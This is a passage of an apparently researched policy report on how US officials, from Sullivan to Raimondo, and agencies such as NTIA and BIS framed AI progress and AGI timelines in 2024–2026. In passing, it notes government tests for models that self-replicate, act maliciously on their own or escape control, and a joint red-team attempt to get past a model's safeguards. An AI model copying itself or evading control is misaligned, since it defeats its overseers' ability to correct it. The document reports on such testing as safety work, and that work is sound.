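The memorandum bound federal agencies as an instruction from the president, but under section 8 nobody could enforce it in court. Shaw explains that a new president can generally revoke a predecessor's memoranda without asking Congress. He expected Trump to cut the provisions on bias and discrimination first. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they imposed no obligations on companies, but he also thought Trump might repeal the whole document for convenience.

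Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, but the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) does not list the memorandum among its revocations. He also ordered two reviews that could have covered it. Officials were to review all actions taken under the revoked orders, and the memorandum resulted from Executive Order 14110. The national security adviser was to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend by 6 March 2025 which to rescind. On 14 March Trump left the AI memorandum in place but cancelled two others, on the foreign-policy workforce and on arms transfers, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

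The memorandum stayed formally in force until June 2026, but that does not show that agencies followed it. Shaw points out that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out an order before he cancels it. Biden had told the agencies to report to the president through the national security adviser but did not require them to publish those reports, so outsiders had no regular way to check whether agencies were complying.

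The public evidence that agencies complied is patchy. AISI published test results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before the end of 2024. The annual reports due in July 2025 probably did not all arrive as Biden ordered, because one was due from the United States Agency for International Development, whose remaining programmes the State Department had taken over three weeks earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) blames the memorandum for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates", which suggests that agencies obeyed at least some of it, although a White House announcing a replacement has reason to exaggerate the original's faults. The same fact sheet reports that in May 2026, with Biden's memorandum still formally in force, the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

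In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. He gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue new rules for AI in national security systems and a new classified annex. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the main change was in testing. Biden had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while Trump wanted the security agencies to test AI themselves and write requirements into contracts. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies.

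Testing for dangerous capabilities changed more than Horowitz's phrase suggests. Trump's tests are meant to check whether the AI that agencies use is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He did not repeat Biden's orders to check whether models could help with biological weapons, behave maliciously on their own or build other dangerous models. However, days before NSPM-11, he had signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw that order and NSPM-11 together as a sign that the administration had become more careful about advanced AI.

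## Jake Sullivan's speech at the National Defense University

Jake Sullivan announced the memorandum on 24 October 2024 in a speech at the National War College, part of the National Defense University. His audience was officers and officials who would have to carry out Biden's orders. The memorandum has one sentence about the impossibility of predicting technology, but Sullivan made that uncertainty one of the main themes of his speech. He began with Dwight Eisenhower's wish for a school that would develop doctrine instead of accepting it, and asked his audience for new doctrine on AI. He argued that AI differed from earlier technologies because of its speed, the uncertainty about its growth, and the leading role of private companies in its development.

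### Speed, and the protein example

Sullivan said that AI was advancing faster than other technologies had, and cited protein folding as evidence. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can act on it. Up to 2018, he said, people had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of work with microscopes and X-rays. Then Google DeepMind showed that AI could predict a structure without laboratory work, and by 2022 the same team had released predictions for hundreds of millions of proteins, almost every one known to science.

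His figures are roughly right. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held close to 150,000 entries at the end of 2018, but many describe the same protein under different conditions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the DeepMind team's paper, gives a count of about 100,000 unique proteins. DeepMind's July 2022 release covered more than 200 million proteins, but the European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the predictions, rated only about 35 per cent as highly accurate. The apparent 1,300-fold increase therefore comes from comparing measurements with predictions of mixed quality. AlphaFold could also predict structures without new laboratory measurements only because it had learned from those that scientists had spent decades making.

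Sullivan then asked his listeners to imagine "that same pace of change" in their own fields, and named nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth. Protein folding suited AI unusually well because researchers had a large public archive to train on and a clear way to see which method worked best. Since 1994 they had run a contest every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Engineers who design stealth aircraft have far less to work with, because governments keep the measurements secret and a real test needs a physical model and a radar range. AlphaFold shows that AI can save decades of work where data are plentiful and success is easy to check, but it is much weaker evidence about fields that lack those advantages. It also does only one job, so its success is little evidence of when a general system might match people across most kinds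 of mental work.

Sullivan's word "imagine" commits him to very little, and some reporters noticed this. The Japan Times (2024) wrote that AI "could impact" everything from nuclear physics to stealth. GZERO Media (2024) quoted his description of the speed as "breathtaking", which he did state outright.

Sullivan's most striking remark about speed was that a tool agencies were working on that day "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now". That was reasonable to say in October 2024. Exactly six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering and did much better than its predecessors on hard mathematics and programming problems. An agency that had started building a code-checking tool in early September might well have wanted to start again by the day of the speech. But the remark doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive,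 because products can go out of date every six weeks for years without the underlying technology reaching human ability.

The government could not move at that speed. DefenseScoop's *New White House directive prods DOD, intelligence agencies to move faster* noted that a working group on buying AI had 210 days, or five six-week periods, to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules.

### "What exactly should we expect next?"

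Sullivan said that "huge uncertainty around AI's growth trajectory" made the speed of AI's development harder to deal with. The people he had consulted while in office, from laboratory heads to civil society advocates, agreed that AI was already having a profound effect on the world but disagreed about what to expect next.

Sullivan said some experts believed that the AI revolution had barely begun. They expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves to unlock paths we didn't know existed", and thought this could happen "well within this decade". If they were right, he said, the country could be close to one of the most significant technological shifts in history.

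Others believed that AI "has or soon will plateau", or at least that progress would slow considerably and more dramatic breakthroughs were further off. They still expected AI to be consequential, but thought the "last-mile work" of applying existing capabilities would matter most for the foreseeable future. For instance, a model that can summarise intelligence reports is of little use until someone installs it on a classified network, finds out what mistakes it makes and trains analysts to check for them.

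Sullivan reported both views and endorsed neither. He introduced the fast-growth view with "some experts believe" and followed it with "if they're right", and he also attributed the plateau view to its holders. The phrase "well within this decade" is therefore part of a view he was reporting, not his own forecast. He did not say how many experts held each view or which he thought more likely. He gave the reasoning behind the plateau view as well as its conclusion, so he seems to have taken it seriously.

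Even the fast-growth view, as Sullivan described it, does not predict AGI. He described rapid growth and gave a rough deadline but didn't mention human-level performance. "Well within this decade" probably means by about 2028, though the phrase is inexact. A listener who already expected AGI would naturally have taken this passage to refer to it, while a general who had never heard the term would have understood only that AI might improve very quickly.

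Sullivan asserted only that the degree of uncertainty was "unprecedented", which is debatable. When President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, nobody had a design that would work, and the physicists who advised the government disagreed about whether one could be found. Truman's officials did know what the weapon would do if it worked, however, whereas Sullivan's experts disagreed about both what AI would be able to do and when, which gives his claim some support.

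### Planning for 2025, 2027 and 2030

Sullivan concluded that he had to make the government ready "for every scenario along the spectrum", wherever AI was headed "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He treated these years as dates to plan for and did not say what AI would be able to do in any of them.

Sullivan's main demand in the speech, faster adoption of AI, is worth meeting whichever experts are right about the pace of progress. He warned that rivals with worse models could gain the advantage by deploying them sooner, and compared this to having the best team but losing because it never took the field. If AI progress has stalled, adoption is most of what remains to compete over. If it is speeding up, an army that already knows how to use today's models will be quicker to use the next ones.

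The case for building many new power stations depends more on whether the fast-growth view is right. "One thing is for certain", Sullivan said: unless the country added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" within a few years, it would risk falling behind. American power stations had a total capacity of roughly 1,200 gigawatts at the time, so adding even 200 would have increased it by about a sixth. This passage is the best sign in the speech that he leaned towards the fast-growth view, because building that much would be very expensive, and it would be odd to do so for a technology that was about to stall.

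This evidence is not conclusive, though. Running existing models for hundreds of millions of users also takes a lot of electricity, and the country could use clean power for other things if AI needed less than expected. Sullivan wanted companies to build their data centres in the United States rather than abroad, which would have mattered even if AI improved slowly. And "risk falling behind" is a mild consequence after such a confident opening.

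### Private companies in the lead

Sullivan said that planning was even harder because companies rather than the government were developing AI. The government had played an early and critical role in nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet. The Defense Department and other agencies had also funded a large share of AI research in the twentieth century, but the private sector had driven much of the progress of the past decade.

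This helps to explain why Sullivan had to ask other people what was coming. In April 1945, Manhattan Project officials could tell Truman that the first atomic bomb should be ready at about the start of August, because the laboratories and factories worked for them. In 2024, the people who knew most about unreleased models worked for companies that had commercial reasons to sound confident. Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report on their largest training runs, but officials could not tell from the amount of computing used what a finished model would be able to do.

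Sullivan thought private leadership was mostly good because it had given the United States a national security lead and spared taxpayers the full cost of training, which he called "staggeringly high". But he also wanted the government to protect competition, privacy and civil rights, and to make sure advanced systems were safe. By January 2025 he was more worried, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor" would require a new kind of relationship between companies and the government.

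### What Sullivan said on his own account

Sullivan hedged less about AI's importance than about its pace. Near the start he said the application of AI "will define the future". Later he said "probably no other technology" would matter more to American security over the coming years. He also said he could see from his position how AI was "already poised to transform the national security landscape", which is firmer than the memorandum's "could transform".

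Sullivan divided the changes from AI into three groups, according to how clearly he could see them. Some had already arrived, in logistics, in finding weaknesses in computer networks and in analysing intelligence. Others were "looming on the horizon", including applications that "will transform the way our military trains and fights". He said nobody could predict the form or speed of the rest. DefenseScoop merged the last two groups, reporting that AI would transform how the military fights but that officials could not easily predict how or when. This makes Sullivan sound less sure about the military changes than he was.

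Both groups of experts could have accepted nearly everything Sullivan said as his own view. Someone who thought AI had peaked in 2024 could still believe that no other technology, including hypersonic missiles and quantum computers, would matter more to national security, since AI was already in use across the government. Software that sorts drone footage in minutes instead of weeks would transform how an army fights without any advance in the models. Sullivan was confident that AI was important, but he gave no date for when it would gain any particular ability.

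Sullivan promised to update the framework on agencies' use of AI regularly because new capabilities might emerge. He wanted rules that could adapt to the moment "no matter what it looks like or how quickly it comes".

Much of the press did not report that the experts Sullivan had consulted disagreed about whether AI would keep improving. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* quoted his warning that the country could squander its lead. The Jakarta Post's *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, concentrated on competition with China and other rivals. Neither mentioned the disagreement.

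### "More technological change in the next ten years"

Turning to America's partners abroad, Sullivan recalled that Biden often said the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty, and added, "He's right." This is the closest Sullivan came to making his own prediction with a timeframe.

Biden (2021) had already used the line in *Address to Joint Session of Congress* on 28 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was asking for what he called the biggest increase in non-defence research and development on record, and he used the line to show how rapidly "artificial intelligence and so much more is changing". He named advanced batteries, biotechnology, computer chips and clean energy as the technologies he wanted the country to dominate.

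By 2023 Biden was using the line mainly about AI, and he had begun to shorten the period. On 20 June he still said ten years, and added that AI was already driving the change (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*). On 21 July he said ten years "or even in the next few years", and called this "an astounding revelation to me" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*). On 30 October, the day he signed Executive Order 14110, he said ten years, "maybe the next 5 years", and added "that's a fact" (Biden and Harris, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*).

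On 24 September 2024, one month before the memorandum, Biden (2024) said in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* that fifty years' worth of change would come "in the next 2 to 10 years". This was the shortest period in any of the statements, though he now qualified it with "I argue". Taken literally, the claim implies an average pace of change five times as fast as before if it takes ten years, and twenty-five times as fast if it takes two. Sullivan used the ten-year version, although Biden had given the bolder one only a month earlier.

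The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejected the claim while Biden was still developing it. ITIF's *Biden Prediction of More Technological Progress in the Next 10 Years* (2023) listed one innovation for every year from 1973 to 2023, from the mobile phone to GPT-4, and argued that nobody could fit as much into a decade. Inventions also take a long time to spread. A Motorola engineer made the first call on a handheld mobile phone in 1973, but companies did not sell them until a decade later, and it took until 2016 for more American adults to live in homes with mobiles than with landlines. ITIF added that innovation gets harder because earlier inventors have already made the basic breakthroughs and newer technologies are more complex.

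ITIF's list shows how much happened in fifty years, but neither it nor Biden's line measures a rate of change, because technological change has no agreed unit. The argument that innovation gets harder is more serious, but it assumes that people will keep doing the research. If AI systems did much of it, as the fast-growth view allows, discoveries could speed up even as each one became harder. The slow spread of mobile phones supports the plateau view's emphasis on the last mile, since even inventions that come quickly may take decades to change how most people live.

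ITIF also worried that politicians who thought progress was inevitable would stop funding it. That was an odd complaint to make about Biden, who had used the line in 2021 to ask Congress for more research money. A speaker can use the line to argue for spending without having worked out what would count as fifty years of change.

Biden was much more cautious about AI itself in the same speech to the United Nations. He said that AI would change how people live, work and fight wars, but only that it "could" bring scientific progress at an unprecedented pace. He then said, "Nothing is certain about how AI will evolve or how it will be deployed." He and Sullivan were both sure that AI mattered but unsure how it would develop, and neither predicted AGI. The line about ten years is not a prediction of AGI either, because it covers all technology.

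### The missing question session

The White House transcript ends just after Sullivan said that he looked forward to the conversation, which did take place. Otis Hinton filmed the event for the university, and the recording, *APNSA Sullivan AI Fireside Chat Hosted by National Defense University* (Hinton, 2024), lasts 1 hour, 3 minutes and 46 seconds. The prepared speech is roughly 4,000 words, which takes about half an hour to deliver. Even allowing for introductions, the questions probably took up a good part of the remaining time.

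DefenseScoop quotes several sentences from Sullivan that are not in the transcript and almost certainly come from his answers to questions. He said that the United States was ahead in "latent capability", meaning AI that existed but that the armed forces had not yet put to use. He asked how to turn it into "actual application on the battlefield", in logistics and in intelligence work. If one part of the armed forces adopted a product from IBM, for example, he wanted the others to be able to use it too, so that they did not end up with competing systems.

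These answers are about making better use of AI that companies had already developed, which also concerned the experts who expected a plateau. They do not show what Sullivan expected, since someone who thought AI was about to accelerate would also have wanted the Pentagon to stop buying incompatible systems. If someone in the audience asked him when AGI would arrive, the White House transcript would not include his answer.

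### The two views against the record to late 2026

Capability data from the two years after the speech are strong evidence against a plateau. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released four months after the speech. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is at least four doublings in little more than a year.

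These figures have limits. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026 it also corrected its model, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent, but that is only about a third of one doubling, so the trend holds. A model that succeeds half the time is still far from one an agency could leave unsupervised. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answer.

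Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 142 in December 2024, for OpenAI's o1, to 167 in September 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 14 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The acceleration therefore began before Sullivan spoke, and the pace has been fairly steady since. Epoch's figures for older models vary slightly between editions, but by much less than the rise. A point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of useful work, so a steady rise is consistent with the repeated doublings that METR found.

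The plateau view was therefore wrong about capability, at least up to late 2026. Its supporters also claimed that applying existing systems would matter most, which is harder to judge because METR and Epoch measure how models perform in tests, not how organisations use them. The fast-growth view did better, since METR's horizons grew exponentially, as its supporters expected. But neither METR's nor Epoch's data can show whether capabilities were "building on themselves" or growing because companies spent more on chips and research. The deadline of "well within this decade" had also not yet passed.

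In 2026, forecasters still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers before the end of 2027. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every four to four and a half months.

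Part of this gap comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do all the work of an AI laboratory but was a mediocre lawyer would fail that test, although it might be enough for the events in *AI 2027*. But definitions do not explain the whole gap. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating how fast AI is improving.

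## Commerce Department speeches, reports and rules

Sullivan left open how capable AI would become. Almost four weeks after his speech, in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo described something much closer to AGI, though she did not use the term and gave no date. She spoke in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. According to TIME, its members came from nine countries and the European Commission. Her department also issued reports and draft rules in 2024, and in writing them it had to decide how much it could know about models that did not yet exist.

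### "The potential to replace the human mind"

Raimondo called AI "a technology like no other in human history". She said earlier technologies automated certain tasks, and the workers they displaced eventually found new jobs. She thought AI was different because its effects would not be confined to particular jobs. She said it "has the potential to replace the human mind", and people along with it.

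Raimondo described a capability closer to AGI than any in Biden's memorandum or Sullivan's speech. A machine that could replace the human mind would be AGI in the plain sense of the term. Her claim goes further than AGI in one respect, because "replace" describes what people would do with such a machine as well as what it could do. A hospital might keep its radiologists even if software read scans better, because the law required a doctor's signature or patients preferred a human. She also said that AI could replace "all of us and our work", which includes plumbers and nurses, and replacing them would require capable robots as well as capable software.

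Raimondo hedged with the word "potential", which, like "could", gives no probability. But she evidently thought the possibility serious enough to mention near the start of a speech to technical experts.

She was more careful about extinction, attributing to "some experts" the worry that AI could go off the rails and cause it. Soon afterwards she warned in her own voice against sleepwalking "into our own undoing", but she had just been talking about unemployment, social disruption and global security, so "undoing" need not mean extinction.

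Raimondo also described a hopeful future with "hundreds of millions of AIs deployed everywhere", helping to solve the world's hardest problems. Amodei's essay a month earlier had described millions of copies of a single powerful model working at once. How ambitious Raimondo's number was depends on what counts as one AI. OpenAI had said in August that more than 200 million people used ChatGPT every week, so if each user's assistant counts, companies had nearly deployed that many already, though those assistants could not yet do much about the world's hardest problems.

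Raimondo's own examples were more modest, including AI that helps doctors read ultrasounds and CT scans, takes paperwork off teachers and speeds up each stage of drug development. She said that 97 per cent of new cancer drugs fail to get through clinical trials, and that finding cures even one year sooner could save millions of lives. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year worldwide, so her estimate holds if the cures saved a few patients in every ten. Nobody knows when scientists would otherwise find those cures, so "one year sooner" does not give a date for them.

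### "Still early"

Raimondo made strong claims about how much AI could change but almost none about when. She said "We are still early in AI's development", which could mean that most of the progress lay ahead. But she finished the sentence with "and we have decisions to make", so she probably meant that people still had time to choose. The optimists Sullivan had cited also thought the AI revolution had barely begun, but they expected great advances within the decade, and Raimondo made no such prediction.

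She also told her audience to prepare workers for "the transition that is coming". She said this more firmly than anything she said about the human mind, but she gave no date. She wanted new training programmes and a restructuring of education for people "at every step of a long career". Governments need many years to restructure education, and the proposal assumes that people will still have long careers, so it suits a change spread over a decade or two better than one that takes three years. However, politicians often propose remedies that are too slow for the problem.

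She ended by saying that the people in the room, and at companies in San Francisco and elsewhere, would develop "the defining technology of this century". She presumably expected this to happen within their working lives, which could still mean several decades.

Raimondo said her main point was that "we have a choice". She asked why anyone would choose to let AI replace people, and she wanted companies to develop it "at a pace that allows us to adjust". She treated the pace of AI as something people decide rather than something to forecast. A confident date for AGI would have weakened her argument, because people who believe it will arrive in 2027 whatever anyone does have little reason to debate how fast to build it. The lack of a date in her speech is therefore poor evidence of what she privately expected.

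Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had little power over the pace of AI development. She said that companies should not release an AI system if governments could not certify it as safe, but she also said that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was not a regulator. She said she did not want to slow innovation, which is hard to reconcile with asking companies to leave workers time to adjust. She also had only two months left in office. Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it was unclear what he would do with AISI, according to Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024).

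### The speech as she delivered it

The Commerce Department published Raimondo's speech as prepared, but reporters' quotations show that she changed some of the wording when she delivered it. In the prepared text, she says that racing ahead with no thought for the consequences "is not the right or smart thing to do". According to TIME, she first said that "advancing AI is the right thing to do", and then made the same objection, saying that advancing it as quickly as possible, "just because we can", was not smart. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* quotes the same version.

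She also changed a line about who decides what AI looks like. In the prepared text, the people developing AI "will ultimately decide". Euronews quotes her as reminding the audience, "You are the ones developing this technology", and then saying, "We can decide what it looks like." "Can" is less certain than "will", and the added sentence places more of the responsibility on the audience.

The line about the human mind did not change, and TIME quotes it word for word. Neither TIME nor Euronews quotes the passages on extinction or hundreds of millions of AIs, so they do not confirm that she said them aloud.

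Many of Raimondo's listeners at the meeting would have understood the term "AGI", but she described the capability in ordinary words. Amodei, who thought that something like AGI might be only two years away, spoke on a panel the same day. TIME reported that he named loss of control over AI as a serious concern and supported mandatory testing. The day before, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended its programme to race to AGI.

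### Raimondo's statements in April and May

Raimondo had been less dramatic in April, when the United States and Britain agreed that their AI safety institutes would develop tests together. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, given at the signing, she called AI "the defining technology of our generation". She said the partnership would help to keep AI safe "both now and in the future" and predicted more partnerships between governments in "the weeks and months ahead". She did not mention AGI, the human mind or extinction.

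Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo ranked AI against the other technologies of a "generation" in April 2024 and of a "century" in November. The later phrase makes a larger claim about AI's importance, but it does not imply that anything will happen sooner. Someone who expected no further progress could have defended the April phrase by pointing to how many people already used chatbots.

Several things could explain why she went further in November. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model with stronger reasoning, in September. She was speaking to AI safety specialists, and for longer than at the signing. Her party had lost the presidential election two weeks earlier, so she had less reason to worry about alarming voters or companies. The two texts don't show which of these mattered most.

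On 21 May Raimondo released a strategic vision for AISI. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* sets out the vision's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. AISI was to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other institutions working in the field. Raimondo said in the US Department of Commerce announcement that it was "paramount that we get this right". The announcement does not mention AGI or describe what future models would be able to do.

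But it does list what AISI, the government body responsible for measuring frontier models, thought was missing in May 2024, including standard ways to measure frontier AI and well-developed methods of testing it. So even if AISI's staff had strong opinions about when AGI would arrive, they had little official data on which to base a published forecast.

### Elizabeth Kelly at CSIS

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, previously worked on Biden's 2023 order at the White House. On 31 July 2024 she discussed her plans with Gregory Allen of CSIS, which published the transcript as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). In one of the department's clearest forecasts, she said that models were scoring higher and higher on scientific benchmarks less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and that "we know that that pace of innovation is likely to continue".

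Kelly's forecast is a little bolder than the memorandum. Biden wrote that AI "may" continue to become more powerful, whereas Kelly said that progress was "likely" to continue at the same rate. She did not say how long it would continue or what AI would be able to do by then.

She also acknowledged how little anyone could foresee, saying that even some developers "continue to be surprised" by what new models can do. AISI had just published draft advice for companies on preventing deliberate misuse of their models, and she promised to keep revising it because "what is true now may not be true in six months". Sullivan later said the tools that agencies were building would last only six weeks. Both were arguing that the government should work faster, and people making that argument tend to shorten the period for effect.

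Allen gave Kelly a chance to discuss AGI when he asked about an open letter that had called for a pause in AI research. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them. Kelly did not discuss that question. She answered with an argument she credited to Raimondo, that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption and adoption drives innovation. Raimondo made the same argument in San Francisco and included the warning about replacement that Kelly had left out.

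Kelly's most useful remarks for forecasting were about computing power. She said most models on the market had used up to about 10²⁵ operations in training, and companies had to report models that used 10²⁶ to the government. Allen noted that this was a tenfold increase in one generation. But Kelly said AISI was interested in more than size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o were smaller models that did better on tests such as GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (dozens of academic subjects).

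If she was right, forecasts of AI progress based on computing power alone will underestimate its speed. For example, if a company found a training method that needed a quarter of the computing, it could use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had needed 10²⁶ under the old method, and it would not have to report the new model.

Paul Christiano, AISI's head of AI safety under Kelly, had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback. In October 2023, before he joined the government, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy. Such AI would be far beyond human ability, so he would presumably have given AGI in the ordinary sense a higher probability at each date. His forecast was not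 AISI's, but it shows that the institute employed at least one senior person who thought transformative AI might come by 2030 but probably would not.

### What NTIA would not extrapolate

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy, had to answer a question from Biden's 2023 order about what the government should do about open models, whose weights anyone can download. The answer depended directly on future models. The government cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

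After collecting 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each kind of risk, and restrict models only if they crossed those thresholds. The report's summary does not mention AGI, and in it NTIA admits that the report offers "relatively little insight" into future open models.

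NTIA wrote in the chapter *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that models were "evolving too rapidly", and extrapolating from their current abilities was "too difficult", to say whether open models would do more harm than good. It added in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that even with a perfect forecast of what models could do, their risks and benefits would be extremely hard to measure, since these also depend on how people use the technology. NTIA gave the example of the World Wide Web, whose early champions expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it might make some people lonely.

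NTIA's doubt went further than Sullivan's. The agency thought that even if experts settled their disagreement about the pace of AI, the government still would not know how AI would affect society.

NTIA suggested using today's best private models to anticipate what open models will be able to do, because the best models usually have private weights and open models catch up later. NTIA thought the delay was "months or years", and commenters' estimates varied. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models and so had an interest in a short delay, argued that the delay was shrinking. It calculated that an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but that Meta's Llama 2 took only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that nobody could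 make a general estimate.

With a delay of six to eighteen months, an ability that a private model had in July 2024 would reach open models between January 2025 and January 2026. This is a reasonable way to estimate when open models will gain an ability, but it cannot predict when any company will first build AGI, because the delay begins only once a private model has the ability.

NTIA warned that unless the government became better at research and monitoring, evidence of a risk "might arise only after" companies had developed or released models that posed it. It also said that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. An agency that expected AGI within two or three years might have found that alarming, but it could still have advised letting companies release the weights of 2024 models, because that did not oblige the government to allow the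 same for 2026 models.

NTIA's chapter on uncertainty comes closest to addressing timing in a footnote that quotes OpenAI. The company had told NTIA that scholars disagreed about "how likely and how soon" catastrophic risks from more advanced AI would arise. NTIA quoted the remark as evidence of uncertainty and gave no view of its own.

### The proposed reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, wanted to know about large models before companies finished them. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would make companies report to it every quarter. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

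- training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines, with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

BIS would then send the company questions about its security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model cause harm. The company would have 30 days to answer.

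A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would take a million seconds, or less than twelve days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, and at a third of it the training would take about five weeks. So BIS wanted to know about any cluster that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month, which would give it an early sign of what a company might train next.

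BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the rule's computing threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It predicted that AI development would "advance over the next few years" and bring more companies within the rule. This prediction was about how many companies would train very large models, not what those models would be able to do.

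BIS's most confident sentence about effects is that these models "will likely drive significant advances" in industries on which national defence depends, such as makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software. It expected better products. A satellite that filters noise more effectively would be a significant advance but not a step towards AGI. Elsewhere BIS asked for the results of tests for "self-replication or propagation", which would show whether a model could copy itself and spread. The request took little effort, so, as with the tests that Biden ordered in the memorandum, it doesn't show that BIS thought this likely.

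In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Raimondo said that AI was "progressing rapidly" and that the rule would help the department "keep pace". Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, wanted a system that would "identify capabilities emerging at the frontier". BIS asked companies for six months' notice of their plans. Beyond that, it made no forecast of its own about what AI would be able to do.

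BIS had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order the rule was based on. But BIS was right that companies would soon pass the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025.

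A week before Biden left office, the department issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful private models.

### The first joint test of a new model

Raimondo told her audience in San Francisco that AISI and its British counterpart had just published their first joint test of a model before its release. The model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quoted Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that Britain had already tested the original version on its own. AISI's own testing began in 2024, as Kelly had agreed in July that it would.

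In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They compared it with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

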